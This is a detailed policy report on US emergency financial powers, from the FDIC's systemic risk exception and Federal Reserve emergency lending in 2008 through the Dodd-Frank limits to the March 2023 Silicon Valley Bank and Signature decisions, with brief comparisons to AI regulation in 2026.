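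The program had two parts. The FDIC guaranteed new senior unsecured debt, up to 125 percent of the amount each bank had outstanding on September 30 that was due by the following June. It also insured, without limit, accounts that pay no interest, which businesses commonly use for payroll and bills. It enrolled every eligible institution free for a month, then charged fees to those that stayed. Over 90 percent of banks with more than $10 billion in assets stayed in each part. The FDIC wanted broad participation so that joining would not mark a bank as weak.

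By the end of 2009 the FDIC had collected $11 billion in fees and surcharges and faced $6.6 billion in claims, of which it expected to recover about $4.9 billion from the failed banks' assets. Nearly all the claims came from the deposit guarantee, which had brought in only $639 million in fees. The deposit guarantee ultimately lost money, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the debt guarantee earned enough that the FDIC levied no special assessment. The gap in borrowing costs had closed almost completely by September 2009. The program's contribution to this is unclear because the Treasury and the Federal Reserve were intervening heavily in the same months.

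The finding of October 14 had no expiry date. The FDIC extended the debt guarantee in March 2009, and the deposit guarantee in August 2009 and again in April 2010. For the 2009 extensions, it consulted other regulators and concluded that it did not need a new finding, although officials agreed that economic conditions had improved.

Citigroup, the third-largest banking company, came close to failing in November 2008. Its shares had traded above $14 earlier in the month and closed at $3.77 on Friday, November 21. That Sunday, the agencies announced a rescue that included sharing losses on a pool of Citigroup's assets. On the final terms, Citigroup would bear the first $39.5 billion of losses and a tenth of the rest. If the assets had lost $50 billion, Citigroup would have paid $40.55 billion and the government $9.45 billion. The Treasury would cover up to $5 billion of the government's share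 and the FDIC up to $10 billion, with a Federal Reserve loan available beyond that. The Treasury and the FDIC received about $7 billion of preferred stock in return. The Treasury separately invested $20 billion of new capital.

The Federal Reserve estimated that Citigroup's failure would cost the most exposed bank about 2.6 percent of its core capital. GAO calls this loss significant, but it is too small to explain the rescue. The stronger argument concerned confidence. Citigroup had more than $500 billion of foreign deposits, against about $30 billion at Wachovia. It had reported that it was well capitalized, so if it failed, investors might stop believing such reports from other banks. It was also a major participant in payment systems and derivatives markets around the world.

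Citigroup's shares rose 58 percent on the Monday, fell sharply again in early 2009 and recovered that spring. By September 2009 the company had recognized $5.3 billion of losses on the covered assets, far below the point at which the government would have had to pay.

### Rescue by announcement

Paulson signed the Citigroup finding only when the parties completed the contract, 53 days after the rescue was announced. During those 53 days, the rescue was already affecting the market, but the duties to document the decision and notify Congress had not yet begun.

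The agencies announced a similar guarantee for Bank of America in January 2009, this time in anticipation of market pressure, according to the Congressional Research Service. The bank asked to cancel it in May, before anyone had agreed to the final terms. In September it paid the government $425 million because the announcement alone had strengthened confidence in the bank. The Treasury never made a systemic risk finding, so it had no duty to notify Congress or keep a record, and GAO had no duty to review the case.

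GAO called such announcements "de facto" determinations. It accepted that officials need flexibility in a crisis and did not propose banning early announcements, but it suggested that Congress require the Treasury to explain in writing why it had delayed a finding or not made one. Congress has since amended the exception twice without adding this requirement. OpenAI's limited release in June 2026 was similar because officials got the result they wanted without a formal finding.

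### Did the law allow a guarantee for every bank?

GAO questioned whether Congress had authorized a program of the kind created in October 2008. It did not object to the procedure, in which both boards voted unanimously and Paulson signed after consulting the President.

One question was whether officials could make a finding about the banking system as a whole. The statute refers to compliance with the least-cost rule "with respect to an insured depository institution," which sounds like a single bank. The agencies replied that in federal statutes the singular normally includes the plural. They also argued that the problem was banks refusing to lend to one another, so waiting for each one to fail would have been slower and more expensive. GAO found some support for this reading. Congress had been thinking about the collapse of big banks when it passed FDICIA, but nothing in the text clearly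 excluded a crisis that began in the system itself. But shortly after FDICIA passed, Senate Banking Committee chairman Donald Riegle had submitted an analysis saying that a finding must concern "a specific, named institution."

GAO was more skeptical about who could receive the help. FDICIA normally bars the FDIC from aiding an open bank unless the bank is in trouble, and another provision normally bars it from using the fund to benefit a bank's parent company or affiliates. But the program helped healthy banks as well as parent companies and affiliates. To justify this, the agencies relied on a phrase in the exception that lets the FDIC "take other action or provide assistance under this section." They argued that the phrase grants two separate powers, and that the usual limits apply to "assistance under this section" but not to "other action."

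GAO raised several objections:

- Congress used "action" and "assistance" interchangeably throughout the section, so the two words probably do not mark out two powers.
- The exception expressly waives the least-cost provisions and mentions no others, which suggests that the other limits still apply.
- On the agencies' reading, any help that broke the limits on "assistance" would become lawful as "other action." The limits would then restrain nobody.
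- Congress passed FDICIA to restrict the FDIC, and it is odd to find the broadest power in the agency's history inside an exception to a cost rule.

The FDIC's conduct also weakened its case. In 1992 it had published a policy that applied the ban on helping healthy banks even after a systemic-risk finding. It followed that policy for Citigroup, declaring the company's banks "troubled" before recommending help. The FDIC said the October program was consistent with this approach, because the program was "other action" and the aid to Citigroup's banks was "assistance." It explained that until 2008 nobody had considered a crisis that began in the industry as a whole. Its published rules for the program did not include this legal theory, so the public had no chance to comment on it.

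The agencies also argued that Congress had accepted what they had done. In May 2009 it had allowed the FDIC to charge parent companies for losses under the exception, and it had not forbidden the FDIC to help those companies. Their other argument was the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. GAO gave both arguments some weight. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so the second would be harder to make today.

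The agencies' reading of the statute was persuasive on whether they could make a system-wide finding, but much less persuasive on who could receive assistance. In a letter printed with the review, Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve chairman, wrote that he was confident the statute authorized everything the agencies had done. The Treasury's general counsel wrote that the Treasury had acted "well within" its authority. No court had ruled on the question, and GAO did not call the program unlawful. It found "some support" for the agencies' position and asked Congress to clarify the law. Congress did so in July 2010 by limiting the exception to banks already in receivership. By then the debt guarantee had been closed to most institutions for almost nine months.

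## Federal Reserve emergency lending and the limits Congress set in 2010

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, which confined the FDIC's exception to failed banks, also narrowed the Federal Reserve's emergency lending power under Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act. In 2008 the Federal Reserve had used that power to keep Bear Stearns, an investment bank, and AIG, an insurance company, out of bankruptcy. Dodd-Frank ended loans of that kind but did not change the words that describe when an emergency exists.

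### From typewriters to Wall Street

The Federal Reserve normally lends only to banks, for limited periods and against certain kinds of collateral. In July 1932, Congress added Section 13(3) to the Federal Reserve Act to let the regional Reserve Banks lend to any "individual, partnership, or corporation" in "unusual and exigent circumstances." Thousands of banks had failed by then, and Wheelock explains in *Emergency Lending to Nonbank Borrowers* that many of the survivors had grown cautious about lending. Federal Reserve officials worried that sound businesses could not borrow enough to stay open.

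The Federal Reserve Banks had made 123 emergency loans to businesses by 1936, worth $1.5 million in all. Walker lists a few in *Emergency Tools to Contain a Financial Crisis*. The largest was $300,000 to Smith-Corona, a typewriter maker. Another company borrowed $25,000 against brewery shares, ten barrels of brandy and 89 barrels of rum. Sastry (2018) notes that the lending power then went unused for more than seven decades.

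The law on collateral partly explains the long gap. The Reserve Banks could accept only the kinds of collateral they took from banks, and securities firms held little such collateral. Congress dropped that requirement in FDICIA, the 1991 act that also imposed the least-cost rule on the FDIC. Senator Christopher Dodd, who proposed the change, wanted the Federal Reserve to be able to help securities firms in a repeat of the 1987 stock market crash. A 2002 review, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve*, reported that some people considered Section 13(3) a harmless anachronism and others considered it "a ticking time bomb of political chicanery."

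### Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and AIG

Bear Stearns financed itself with short-term debt that it had to keep renewing. In March 2008 its lenders, worried about its losses on mortgages, stopped renewing that debt. This resembled a bank run, except that the lenders were professional investors. On Friday, March 14, the Federal Reserve lent $12.9 billion, through JPMorgan Chase, to keep the firm going. JPMorgan agreed on Sunday to buy Bear Stearns but would not take about $30 billion of its assets, mostly tied to mortgages.

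Section 13(3) allowed the Federal Reserve to make loans, not to buy assets. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York therefore created a company, Maiden Lane LLC, and lent it $28.82 billion to buy the assets. JPMorgan lent another $1.15 billion and agreed to bear losses up to that amount before the Federal Reserve lost anything. Maiden Lane had repaid both lenders with interest by November 2012. Paul Volcker, a former Federal Reserve chairman, said at the time of the deal that it went "to the very edge of its lawful and implied powers."

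Six months later Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, ran into similar trouble, and the Federal Reserve refused to help. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on September 15. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, said Lehman had far too little collateral for a loan of the size it needed. The economists William Cline and Joseph Gagnon, whom Walker cites, judged that Lehman was deeply insolvent, meaning that its debts far exceeded its assets. But a later New York Times investigation reported that staff at the New York Fed had been leaning toward the view that Lehman was narrowly solvent, and that their analysis never reached senior officials. The commission that investigated the crisis reported that the Federal Reserve gave it no written analysis of the collateral shortfall. Section 13(3) did not require officials to write one, because it required findings only before a loan.

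The next day the Federal Reserve offered AIG a loan of up to $85 billion. AIG had written more than $400 billion of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. Downgrades of its own credit rating had forced it to find billions of dollars in collateral at once. The loan ran for two years at 8.5 percentage points above the rate banks charged one another. The government also took a claim on 79.9 percent of AIG's shares, and a shareholder later sued over it. AIG secured the loan with its general assets, including its shares in profitable insurance companies. Bernanke believed AIG was short of cash rather than insolvent.

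The original loan to AIG was too small and its terms were too harsh. On October 8 the Federal Reserve offered the company another $37.8 billion. In November it cut the original loan's interest rate by 5.5 percentage points, extended the term to five years, and set the limit at $60 billion. It also replaced the October loan with a promise to finance up to $52.5 billion of asset purchases. The Treasury put in $40 billion of new capital at the same time.

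The Federal Reserve also created six programs in 2008 for whole markets, including one for commercial paper, the short-term debt that large companies use to cover their running costs. Lending under Section 13(3) peaked at $710 billion that November. Borrowers repaid all of it, and the Federal Reserve earned more than $30 billion. The Congressional Research Service cautions that some of the loans still had fewer safeguards than ordinary lending to banks, and so carried more risk for taxpayers.

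### The procedure since 2010

Dodd-Frank kept the older conditions and added new ones:

| | Until 2010 | Since 2010 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | "Unusual and exigent circumstances" | Same |
| Vote | Five of the seven governors | Same |
| Other credit | Evidence that the borrower cannot get enough from other banks | Same |
| Treasury Secretary | No required role | Must approve every program in advance |
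| Who may borrow | Any individual, partnership or corporation | Participants in a program with "broad-based eligibility" |
| Insolvent borrowers | No explicit bar | Barred |
| Collateral | Must satisfy the Reserve Bank | Must also protect taxpayers from losses; the Reserve Bank must assign it a value |
| Report to Congress | From October 2008, within 7 days, then every 60 | Within 7 days, then every 30 |

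The trigger has no legal definition beyond the suggestion that conditions are not normal. Alvarez, Schaffer and colleagues (2015) confirmed in a memo to the governors, *Final amendments to the emergency lending provisions to implement the Dodd-Frank Act*, that the act had not changed the trigger. Some members of the public asked the Federal Reserve to define the phrase in its regulations. It instead required the Board to publish a description of the circumstances within seven days of authorizing a program.

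If fewer than five governors are in office, all of them must agree. The U.S. Code's *Enumerated powers* section also provides for a night when most of the Board is out of reach. As few as two governors may then authorize a loan, provided that every available governor takes part and agrees. They must make the usual findings and several more:

- The loan is necessary to prevent or reduce serious harm to the economy or the financial system.
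- They have tried every means of reaching their colleagues.
- The matter cannot wait until enough governors can vote.

Congress requires more explanation when fewer than five governors approve an emergency loan. Those governors must make a finding of serious harm, which the usual five-vote procedure does not require, and record their findings in writing for the absent governors and the chairs of two congressional committees. The Federal Reserve must also be able to demand repayment at any time.

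Two of the other conditions can be met quickly. A Reserve Bank may rely on general market conditions, or on the borrower's own statement, as evidence that other credit is unavailable. It may also accept a written certification from the borrower's chief executive that the firm is not insolvent. A program can therefore lend to many firms without first examining each one's accounts. If a borrower lies, the whole loan falls due immediately and the Federal Reserve refers the case to law enforcement.

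The section, as the Federal Reserve publishes it, requires the report to Congress to give the justification for the loan, the recipients, the amount, the terms and the expected cost to taxpayers. The chairman can ask for the borrowers' names to stay confidential, in which case only the leading members of the two committees see them. The public learns the names a year after the program ends. The delay is a compromise, since a firm named as an emergency borrower may look weak and suffer a run. Banks generally suffered runs in the 1930s when the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender, published which ones it had helped. GAO may audit a program for favoritism or poor control of collateral, but it may not evaluate the program's economic merits.

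### What counts as "broad-based"

Dodd-Frank states that a program is not broad-based if its purpose is to help "a single and specific company" avoid bankruptcy, or if it takes assets off one company's books. The Federal Reserve's first draft of a rule repeated those words. Critics objected that officials could get around them by putting two failing firms into one program. The final rule, which the Federal Reserve (2015) adopted that November, requires every program to meet three conditions:

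- Its purpose is to provide cash to an identifiable market or sector of the financial system.
- Its purpose is not to help one or more specific companies avoid bankruptcy.
- At least five firms or people are eligible.

A joint program for Bear Stearns and AIG would fail the last two conditions. Adding more failing companies would not make it pass, because the ban on rescuing specific companies applies to any number of them. The 2008 programs for commercial paper and money market funds would pass. The rule also forbids lending to a healthy company that intends to pass the money to an insolvent one. It treats a company as insolvent if it has generally not paid its undisputed debts over the previous 90 days. Loans must carry an interest rate above the market rate in normal times, so that borrowers leave when conditions improve. Each program ends after a year unless five governors and the Treasury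 Secretary renew it.

A program needs only five eligible firms, so it could still qualify if just one firm used it. A bipartisan bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and David Vitter would have required that at least five institutions be able to participate "in a significant manner." The Federal Reserve set the five-firm minimum by rule, so a later Board could amend it, but only Congress can lift the statutory ban on single-company programs.

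### The same treatment for the FDIC

Congress did not change the trigger for the systemic risk exception, but the FDIC may now use the exception only to wind up a failed bank. Wachovia, Citigroup and Bank of America were all still open when officials announced their rescues, so the FDIC could not offer them the same help today.

Congress also barred the FDIC from using the exception for a general guarantee of bank debt, as the agency had done in October 2008. Guarantees for solvent banks and their parent companies now follow a separate procedure. Under the U.S. Code, two-thirds of the serving members of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of those of the Federal Reserve Board must find that a "liquidity event" exists, which roughly means that cash and credit have become very hard to obtain across the markets. They must make this finding in writing and evaluate the evidence that inaction would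 do serious damage and that guarantees are needed. The Treasury Secretary, after consulting the President, then sets the maximum amount. Congress must pass a joint resolution before the FDIC can guarantee anything.

Timothy Geithner, then Treasury Secretary, had objected to the last step. In his account, Senator Dodd promised to fix it in the final negotiations, but an aide later said that the guarantees were "off the table" and hoped there would be no crisis before Congress could return to them.

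In all these changes, Congress kept the triggers open and restricted whom officials may help and in what form. It also set no ceiling on the total that the Federal Reserve may lend. An open trigger can cover a crisis that nobody predicted, while limits on recipients address the public's main complaint in 2008, that officials were picking particular firms to save. The AI bills of July 2026 do nearly the reverse, with detailed triggers and orders aimed at a single developer. The reason for the difference is that a loan favors the firm that receives it, while a stop order burdens its target. A five-firm minimum would make little sense for a stop order, which has to reach the one dangerous model.

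### The narrowed power in 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic was the first large test of the new limits. The Congressional Research Service describes six programs that the Federal Reserve opened in March 2020. Four closely resembled programs from 2008 and supported commercial paper, securities dealers, money market funds and the market for packaged consumer and business loans. The other two were new and bought corporate bonds, one from the companies that issued them and the other from investors.

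The Federal Reserve could create these programs without Congress having anticipated a pandemic. Each served a market under published general terms. The commercial paper program was open to any US issuer with a high enough credit rating, charged two percentage points over a benchmark rate, and limited how much each issuer could sell. The bond programs required an investment-grade rating and substantial US operations, and excluded companies that received direct federal pandemic aid.

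The Treasury Secretary approved all six programs, and the Treasury pledged $10 billion against losses on each except the one for securities dealers. Any loss would still have fallen on the federal government. A relief bill that the Senate passed on March 25 provided between $454 billion and $500 billion more to support such lending. The Treasury's role later limited the lending, when the Secretary refused in November 2020 to extend several programs.

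Under the limits, a program must exist to supply cash to the financial system, but its borrowers can be nonfinancial firms such as manufacturers or retailers. The Federal Reserve also bought the bonds and commercial paper the way it had bought Bear Stearns' assets, by lending to companies it had created. Dodd-Frank bars using such a company to take assets off a single firm's books, but not using one for a whole market. The Federal Reserve used Section 13(3) again in March 2023, for the Bank Term Funding Program.

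### Did Congress cut too much?

Walker, a retired banking lawyer who began his career at the Federal Reserve, thinks the ban on single-firm loans was a serious mistake. He bases this on the work of the English journalist Walter Bagehot, who advised central banks in 1873 to lend freely in a panic to solvent borrowers, against good collateral and at a high rate. Bagehot wanted them to lend to anyone who met those terms and did not call for programs open to a whole class of firms. By that standard, a well-secured loan to one solvent company is ordinary central banking, and only putting money into an insolvent company is a "bailout". Walker argues that the Bear Stearns and AIG loans met the standard, and that the financial system would have crashed if either firm had failed.

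He also worries that if the Federal Reserve must wait for a whole market to falter, its loans may come too late, because one company can do great damage before the rest of its industry is in trouble. He cites a Bipartisan Policy Center paper, according to which AIG would have collapsed long before the entire insurance industry was at risk. A cyberattack could also leave a single sound company short of cash, and the Federal Reserve could not lend to that company alone unless it was a bank.

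Walker's evidence that officials can be trusted with the power is weaker. He points out that the Federal Reserve did not use the power for about 76 years, despite suggestions that it rescue New York City in 1975 and the airlines after September 11, 2001. But for most of that time the collateral rules kept it from lending to securities firms. He also cites a $12 billion gain on the Bear Stearns and AIG loans, but the Treasury had put tens of billions of dollars of capital into AIG, which made the Federal Reserve's loan much safer.

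Analysts disagree about whether AIG met Bagehot's conditions. The Levy Economics Institute concluded that AIG was insolvent and paid 8.5 to 12 percent interest when bonds of similar quality yielded 17 percent or more. Walker replies that the institute did not support its finding of insolvency and ignored the assets behind the loan. The question is hard to settle because a firm that is insolvent at panic prices may be solvent once the panic ends. Walker wants the Federal Reserve to publish in advance how it will judge solvency, and he suggests valuing assets closer to normal prices. That would make the decision more consistent, but officials would still have to guess how far prices will recover.

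Bernanke, who led the rescues, said that the Federal Reserve had lent to Bear Stearns and AIG because the government had no safe way to wind down a large financial firm that was not a bank. Dodd-Frank created one, the orderly liquidation authority, and barred the Federal Reserve from repeating such rescues. Bernanke welcomed getting the Federal Reserve out of "bailing out failing behemoths." This is a good reason for the ban if the new authority works. But the authority was untested when Walker wrote, and liquidation is a drastic remedy for a company that only needs cash for a few weeks.

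Jeffrey Lacker, then president of the Richmond Fed, wanted to go further and repeal Section 13(3) altogether, because he thought any power to rescue firms encourages investors to expect rescues. Sheila Bair, who chaired the FDIC during the crisis, also thought the rules should be tighter. Lehman's failure gives their view some support. Investors who had seen Bear Stearns rescued may have expected the same for Lehman, and some economists think this mistaken expectation made the panic worse. Under a firm ban, investors would at least know what to expect, if they believed officials would keep to it.

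The requirement that Congress approve debt guarantees is harder to defend than the ban on single-firm loans. Nothing replaced the FDIC's lost power to guarantee debt without that approval, and legislators would have to vote during a panic. Bernanke, who accepted the trade that ended single-firm loans, thought some of the extra restrictions unwise and recalled that the House had first rejected the Treasury's rescue plan in 2008. Geithner wrote that losing both the guarantees and the single-firm loans "could be disastrous."

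The House has twice voted to change the trigger too. In November 2015 it voted 241 to 185 for a bill that would have limited Section 13(3) to circumstances that threaten the country's financial stability. Lending would also have required the votes of nine regional Reserve Bank presidents and regulators' certification that each borrower was solvent. Janet Yellen, then the Federal Reserve's chair, wrote that the bill would "essentially repeal the Federal Reserve's remaining ability to act in a crisis." The House passed the same language again in 2017, but it never became law.

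## The weekend of 10 to 12 March 2023

On Sunday, March 12, 2023, officials used both emergency powers that Congress had narrowed in 2010. They used the systemic risk exception to protect the depositors of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, and Section 13(3) to create a new program of loans to banks that were still open. The certification took roughly two days, according to GAO's January 2025 report on the episode, and most of the formal steps happened in one afternoon.

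### The run

Silicon Valley Bank held the cash of technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that financed them. It had put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On Wednesday, March 8, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling securities and planned to raise new capital. The next day, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, nearly a quarter of the bank's deposits at the end of 2022. Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, explained in his Senate testimony, *Bank Oversight* (2023), that the depositors knew one another through the venture capital firms and "essentially acted together."

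On Thursday evening and Friday morning, Silicon Valley Bank warned that it expected even larger withdrawals on Friday. It did not have the cash or collateral to meet them, and California's banking regulator closed it that day. The FDIC, as receiver, moved the insured deposits to a temporary bank. About 88 percent of the deposits were uninsured and were not moved. Many of them belonged to companies that needed the cash to pay their staff.

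Janet Yellen, by then Treasury Secretary, called the regulators together on Friday. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2023) of the meeting, sent out at 2:32 p.m., reported her view that the banking system was resilient. But runs had already begun at other banks. Signature Bank in New York lost $18.6 billion, a fifth of its deposits, "in a matter of hours," according to Harris (2023), the head of the state's financial regulator. First Republic, a San Francisco bank with many wealthy customers, lost about $25 billion the same day.

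### Sunday's decisions

The Federal Reserve's *Closed Board Meeting on March 12, 2023* (2023) and the transcript of the FDIC's *Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2023) give the times of the two board meetings. Two news reports, Megerian's *Silicon Valley Bank won't get a federal bailout, says Janet Yellen* (2023) and Lichtenberg's *'Systemic risk exception' invoked to fully protect all Silicon Valley Bank depositors* (2023), cover the start and end of the day.

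| Eastern time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 9:59 a.m. | The Associated Press reports that Yellen has ruled out a bailout of Silicon Valley Bank |
| 1:30 p.m. | The Federal Reserve Board meets |
| Afternoon | Yellen meets President Joe Biden |
| 4:49 and 4:51 p.m. | FDIC lawyers sign the staff memo recommending the exception |
| 5:03 p.m. | The FDIC's board begins its meeting |
| 5:17 p.m. | The board adjourns after a unanimous vote for the exception |
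| By 6:41 p.m. | New York's regulator has closed Signature, Yellen has made both findings, and the agencies have announced them |

The Federal Reserve's *Board Votes 2023* (2023) lists two votes that day, one on the exception and one on the lending program. All six governors then in office supported both.

The FDIC's directors met for 14 minutes. Two of the five, Travis Hill and Jonathan McKernan, were attending their first board meeting. After staff presented the cases, the chairman, Martin Gruenberg, invited questions, and nobody had any. He said the directors had been able to read the papers beforehand, but the lawyers had signed the main memo only 12 minutes before the meeting began. Staff at the Treasury and two other agencies had already commented on drafts. If anyone challenged the argument, they did so in those exchanges, because the meeting added almost no scrutiny.

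The directors changed one word of the draft resolution, which had stated that New York "may" close Signature that day. The version in the FDIC's *Minutes of the March 12, 2023 Special Meeting* (2023) has "will." The FDIC could use the exception only for a bank in receivership, but the board was recommending it for Signature before the state had closed the bank.

The FDIC's resolution also covered First Republic, which it said California "may" close, so the vote would already have been in place if the bank had failed that night. But the resolution let Gruenberg send a recommendation only for banks entering receivership, and First Republic stayed open. He therefore sent Yellen two letters, *Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) and *Signature Bank* (2023), and Powell (2023), the Federal Reserve's chair, sent two of his own.

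Whether New York had to close Signature that day is disputed. Barney Frank, a former congressman on the bank's board, believed that withdrawals had stabilized by Sunday morning. The regulator's spokesperson replied that withdrawal requests were "still pending and mounting," according to American Banker's *Signature Bank was seized after leaders caused 'crisis of confidence'*. The FDIC's later review, as reported by National Mortgage News, supports the regulator. It found that by Sunday afternoon customers had asked to wire out $7.9 billion, but the bank had only $3 billion available.

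### What officials knew

The FDIC and the Federal Reserve gave six reasons for their recommendations: withdrawals at other banks, pressure on banks' cash, scarcer credit, disruption to businesses, weaker market confidence and wider economic harm. Officials expected the other five harms to result largely from the withdrawals, so the case for the exception depended on whether losses for uninsured depositors at the two banks would cause runs to spread to other banks.

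There was good evidence that runs had already spread. Over the weekend, examiners collected current figures on withdrawals, cash and borrowing from regional banks and the largest banks. They found that companies were moving large uninsured sums out of several banks. The FDIC's staff memo, Tetrick's *Systemic Risk Exception Recommendation* (2023), reported that some banks had struggled to meet withdrawals on Friday. Some could not borrow enough against their collateral, and others had bond losses that cut them off from funding. The industry had $620 billion of unrealized losses on securities at the end of 2022, so forced sales could have weakened many more banks.

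The memo was less precise about what would happen next, predicting "a wave of bank failures" without estimating how many banks would fail or how likely this was. Powell's letters were shorter still and gave no figures. Each cited the failed bank's uninsured deposits and "the substantial deposit runs occurring at other banks."

The memo may have overstated the uninsured share of Signature's deposits, which it put at about 90 percent at the end of 2022. The FDIC later estimated 67 percent at the time of failure, and Friday's withdrawals were too small to explain the whole difference. Even 67 percent was high enough to leave the bank exposed to a run, so the lower figure would probably not have changed the decision.

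Treasury staff checked the recommendations against banks' public filings, which were ten weeks old. They also spoke to asset managers and a venture capital trade association, and heard from banks similar to the failed ones. Many of these contacts stood to gain from a guarantee, though their warnings about missed payrolls could still have been accurate. The regulators' figures on withdrawals came from the banks that the regulators supervised.

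### The alternatives

Under the least-cost rule, uninsured depositors would have shared the losses. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDIC now estimates that protecting them cost $16.7 billion, which it recovers through a charge on banks. The two banks had very roughly $150 billion to $165 billion of uninsured deposits when they failed, so the average loss would have been about ten cents on the dollar. Nobody knew this on Sunday, and depositors at other banks could have feared much larger losses.

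Signature's uninsured depositors would also have had to wait. The FDIC's board authorized staff to pay them an early installment of up to half of the expected recovery. A company with $10 million above the insurance limit and an expected recovery of 90 percent would have received at most $4.5 million at first. That might have covered the next payroll for many companies, but it would have confirmed to large depositors at other banks that they could lose money.

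A buyer willing to take on all the deposits might have made the exception unnecessary. Ryan Tetrick, who wrote the staff memo, told the board that Signature and First Republic had deteriorated too fast for a full search. According to ABA Banking Journal (2023), Senate Republicans later argued that quicker action could have produced a sale and avoided the exception. The FDIC sold much of Signature a week later and much of Silicon Valley Bank a week after that, both to regional banks. But these buyers bid after the guarantee had stopped the runs, so the sales don't show that anyone would have taken all the deposits on Sunday at an acceptable price.

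### Which deposits were safe

Yellen made a separate finding for each bank. The FDIC then moved all their deposits to bridge banks, which are temporary banks that it runs until it finds a buyer. Customers could use their money on Monday. Shareholders and bondholders got no protection, and senior managers lost their jobs.

The findings did not change the insurance limit at any other bank. If a third bank had failed, its uninsured depositors would have needed a new finding by Yellen, and she had no obligation to make one. Officials nevertheless described the policy in broader terms. In their joint announcement, reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Treasury, Fed, and FDIC Issue Joint Statement* (2023), they promised to protect the economy by "strengthening public confidence in our banking system." Barr told the Senate two weeks later that the actions showed "we are committed to ensuring that all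 deposits are safe."

A business with $2 million at another regional bank could easily have taken Barr's words as a guarantee, but his statement gave it no legal claim. The ambiguity let officials benefit from a wider promise without determining that the law allowed it or estimating its cost, much as they had with the unfinished Bank of America rescue in 2009.

### The Bank Term Funding Program

The Federal Reserve's new program offered banks loans of up to a year against Treasury and government agency securities, which it valued at par (face value) rather than at market price.

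Suppose a bank owns bonds with a face value of $10 billion that would now sell for $8.5 billion. If it sells them to pay departing depositors, it loses $1.5 billion, which may cause it to fail. Under the program, it could borrow the full $10 billion and keep the bonds. The bank would still have the loss but would not have to realize it during a run.

In this example the Federal Reserve lends $1.5 billion more than the bonds would sell for, and some of that is at risk if the bank fails. Federal Reserve staff nevertheless concluded that the program met the legal conditions, including the one on protecting taxpayers from losses. The Treasury approved the program and pledged $25 billion against losses, from a fund set up in the 1930s to stabilize the dollar. The program was open to banks across the country and to US branches of foreign banks, so it easily met the requirement for broad eligibility.

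The Bank Term Funding Program became the main source of Federal Reserve credit to banks later in 2023, and the Federal Reserve stopped making new loans under it in March 2024. How much the program could help a bank depended on what the bank owned. It did not accept home loans as collateral, and First Republic's main business was home loans, many of them too large for the government-backed mortgage agencies.

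### Did the action work?

GAO concluded that protecting the depositors "likely helped prevent further financial instability." It compared financial conditions before and after the weekend:

| Measure | After the failures | Complication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deposits at banks outside the 25 largest | Outflows slowed in the first week and stabilized in the second | Deposits were still slightly below their earlier level at the end of 2023 |
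| Cost of insuring regional banks' debt against default | Rose until the end of March | Stayed mostly above 2022 levels for the rest of the year |
| Regional bank shares | Fell, then stabilized after March 13 | Investors still had some concerns at the end of the year |
| Expected stock-market volatility | Peaked on March 13, then fell | The jump was smaller than several in 2022 |
| Extra interest that large financial firms paid on short-term debt | Rose for about two weeks, then stabilized | The peak was similar to several in 2022 |

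The timing fits GAO's conclusion, but GAO repeatedly acknowledged that it could not tell what would have happened without the exception. It also could not separate the effect of the exception from that of the lending program, which the agencies announced the same evening. FDIC and Federal Reserve staff believed their actions had limited contagion but admitted that they could not easily attribute the improvement to those actions.

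The mild readings on volatility and short-term debt are consistent with either a successful rescue or a danger that was never very large. The deposit figures are better evidence that the rescue worked, because money was leaving smaller banks and the outflow slowed soon after the announcement. But it may have slowed because the most frightened depositors had already moved their money.

### The dispute over the finding

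Critics doubted that Silicon Valley Bank, the country's 16th-largest bank, and Signature, the 29th, were large enough to endanger the financial system. Jacobin's *The Fed Insisted Silicon Valley Bank Posed No Risk to the Financial System* (2023) pointed out that the Federal Reserve had approved Silicon Valley Bank's merger with another bank in 2021, judging that the larger firm would pose no such danger. Interest rates were still very low then, and banks had not yet built up the bond losses that made depositors nervous in 2023. The approval is stronger evidence that regulators are poor at identifying dangerous banks in advance than that they were wrong to see a systemic risk in 2023.

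In a letter to Yellen, McHenry and Hill (2023), the Republican chairman and vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, focused on how quickly officials had reversed themselves. They noted that on Friday officials had treated the failure as "an idiosyncratic event." They wrote that the basis for her findings "remains unclear" and asked what had changed by Sunday and at what time each official had acted. GAO's report partly explains the change: Treasury staff learned over the weekend that runs were under way at other banks. But the report came out almost two years after the letter, and the public announcement had offered little evidence.

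Gruenberg defended the decision at a Senate hearing that month. "There would have been a contagion," he said, according to Axios' *Key takeaways from first major Silicon Valley Bank collapse hearing* (2023). The runs at Signature and First Republic partly support his claim, since they began before any uninsured depositor had taken a loss. A critic could still argue that the lending program alone would have protected the other banks. This objection is harder to answer because officials introduced both measures together, so neither was tested alone. The best reply is that the program could do little for a bank like First Republic, which held mostly home loans.

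First Republic failed anyway, on May 1, and JPMorgan Chase bought it with all its deposits. The FDIC did not need the exception, even though First Republic was slightly larger than Silicon Valley Bank. Critics can cite this as proof that an ordinary sale was possible for a bank of that size. But the FDIC had seven weeks to prepare, and might not have had that time if First Republic's depositors had seen uninsured customers lose money in March.

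## Designating firms as systemically important and winding them up

The systemic risk exception covers only insured banks, so it could not rescue another AIG or Lehman Brothers. The Dodd-Frank Act created two powers for large financial firms like these. Designation lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council put a firm under Federal Reserve supervision while it is still healthy, and the procedure normally takes months. Orderly liquidation authority lets the Treasury Secretary hand a failing firm to the FDIC, and if the firm objects, a court has 24 hours to rule. No firm is designated today, and no Secretary has used the liquidation authority.

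### Two tests, a vote and a hearing

Section 113 of the act gives two alternative tests. The council may designate a firm if "material financial distress" there could threaten the country's financial stability. It may also do so if the nature, size, concentration, interconnectedness or mix of the firm's activities could. The second test does not depend on distress, so a financially healthy firm can meet it if the way it does business endangers others.

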